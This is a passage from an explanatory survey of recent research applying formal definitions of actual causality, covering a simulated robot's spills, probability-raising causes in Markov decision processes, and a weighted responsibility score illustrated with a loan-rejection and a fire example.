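Engineers have begun to apply these definitions. In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) used Fenton-Glynn's definition to find out why a simulated robot spilled what it was pouring, the first practical use of the definition they knew of. They inferred a causal graph from simulated trials and estimated the probabilities with neural networks. After a spill, their method looks for other values of a variable, such as the width of the receiving container, that would have brought the probability of spilling below a threshold, and picks the one closest to the original.

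*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) turns the same definition into a logical formula for finding causes in systems that behave randomly. Researchers also still use plain probability-raising. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) gives a method for finding the states that raise the probability of an unwanted outcome in a system whose probabilities are uncertain.

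Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They imagine a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her credit would not have helped, and neither would changing only her sex, since the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her for that. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, being a man would have got her the loan, so her sex caused the rejection and her credit did not.

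Halpern's definition requires that at least one choice of facts to hold fixed reveals such a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over the choices, giving some more weight than others. They compare two people who each drop a lit match. The first drops it beside a fuel pump. The second drops it far away, where it sets fire to the tail of a squirrel that then runs to the pump. Halpern's definition counts both as causes of the fire, but a weighted score can give the second person less responsibility.
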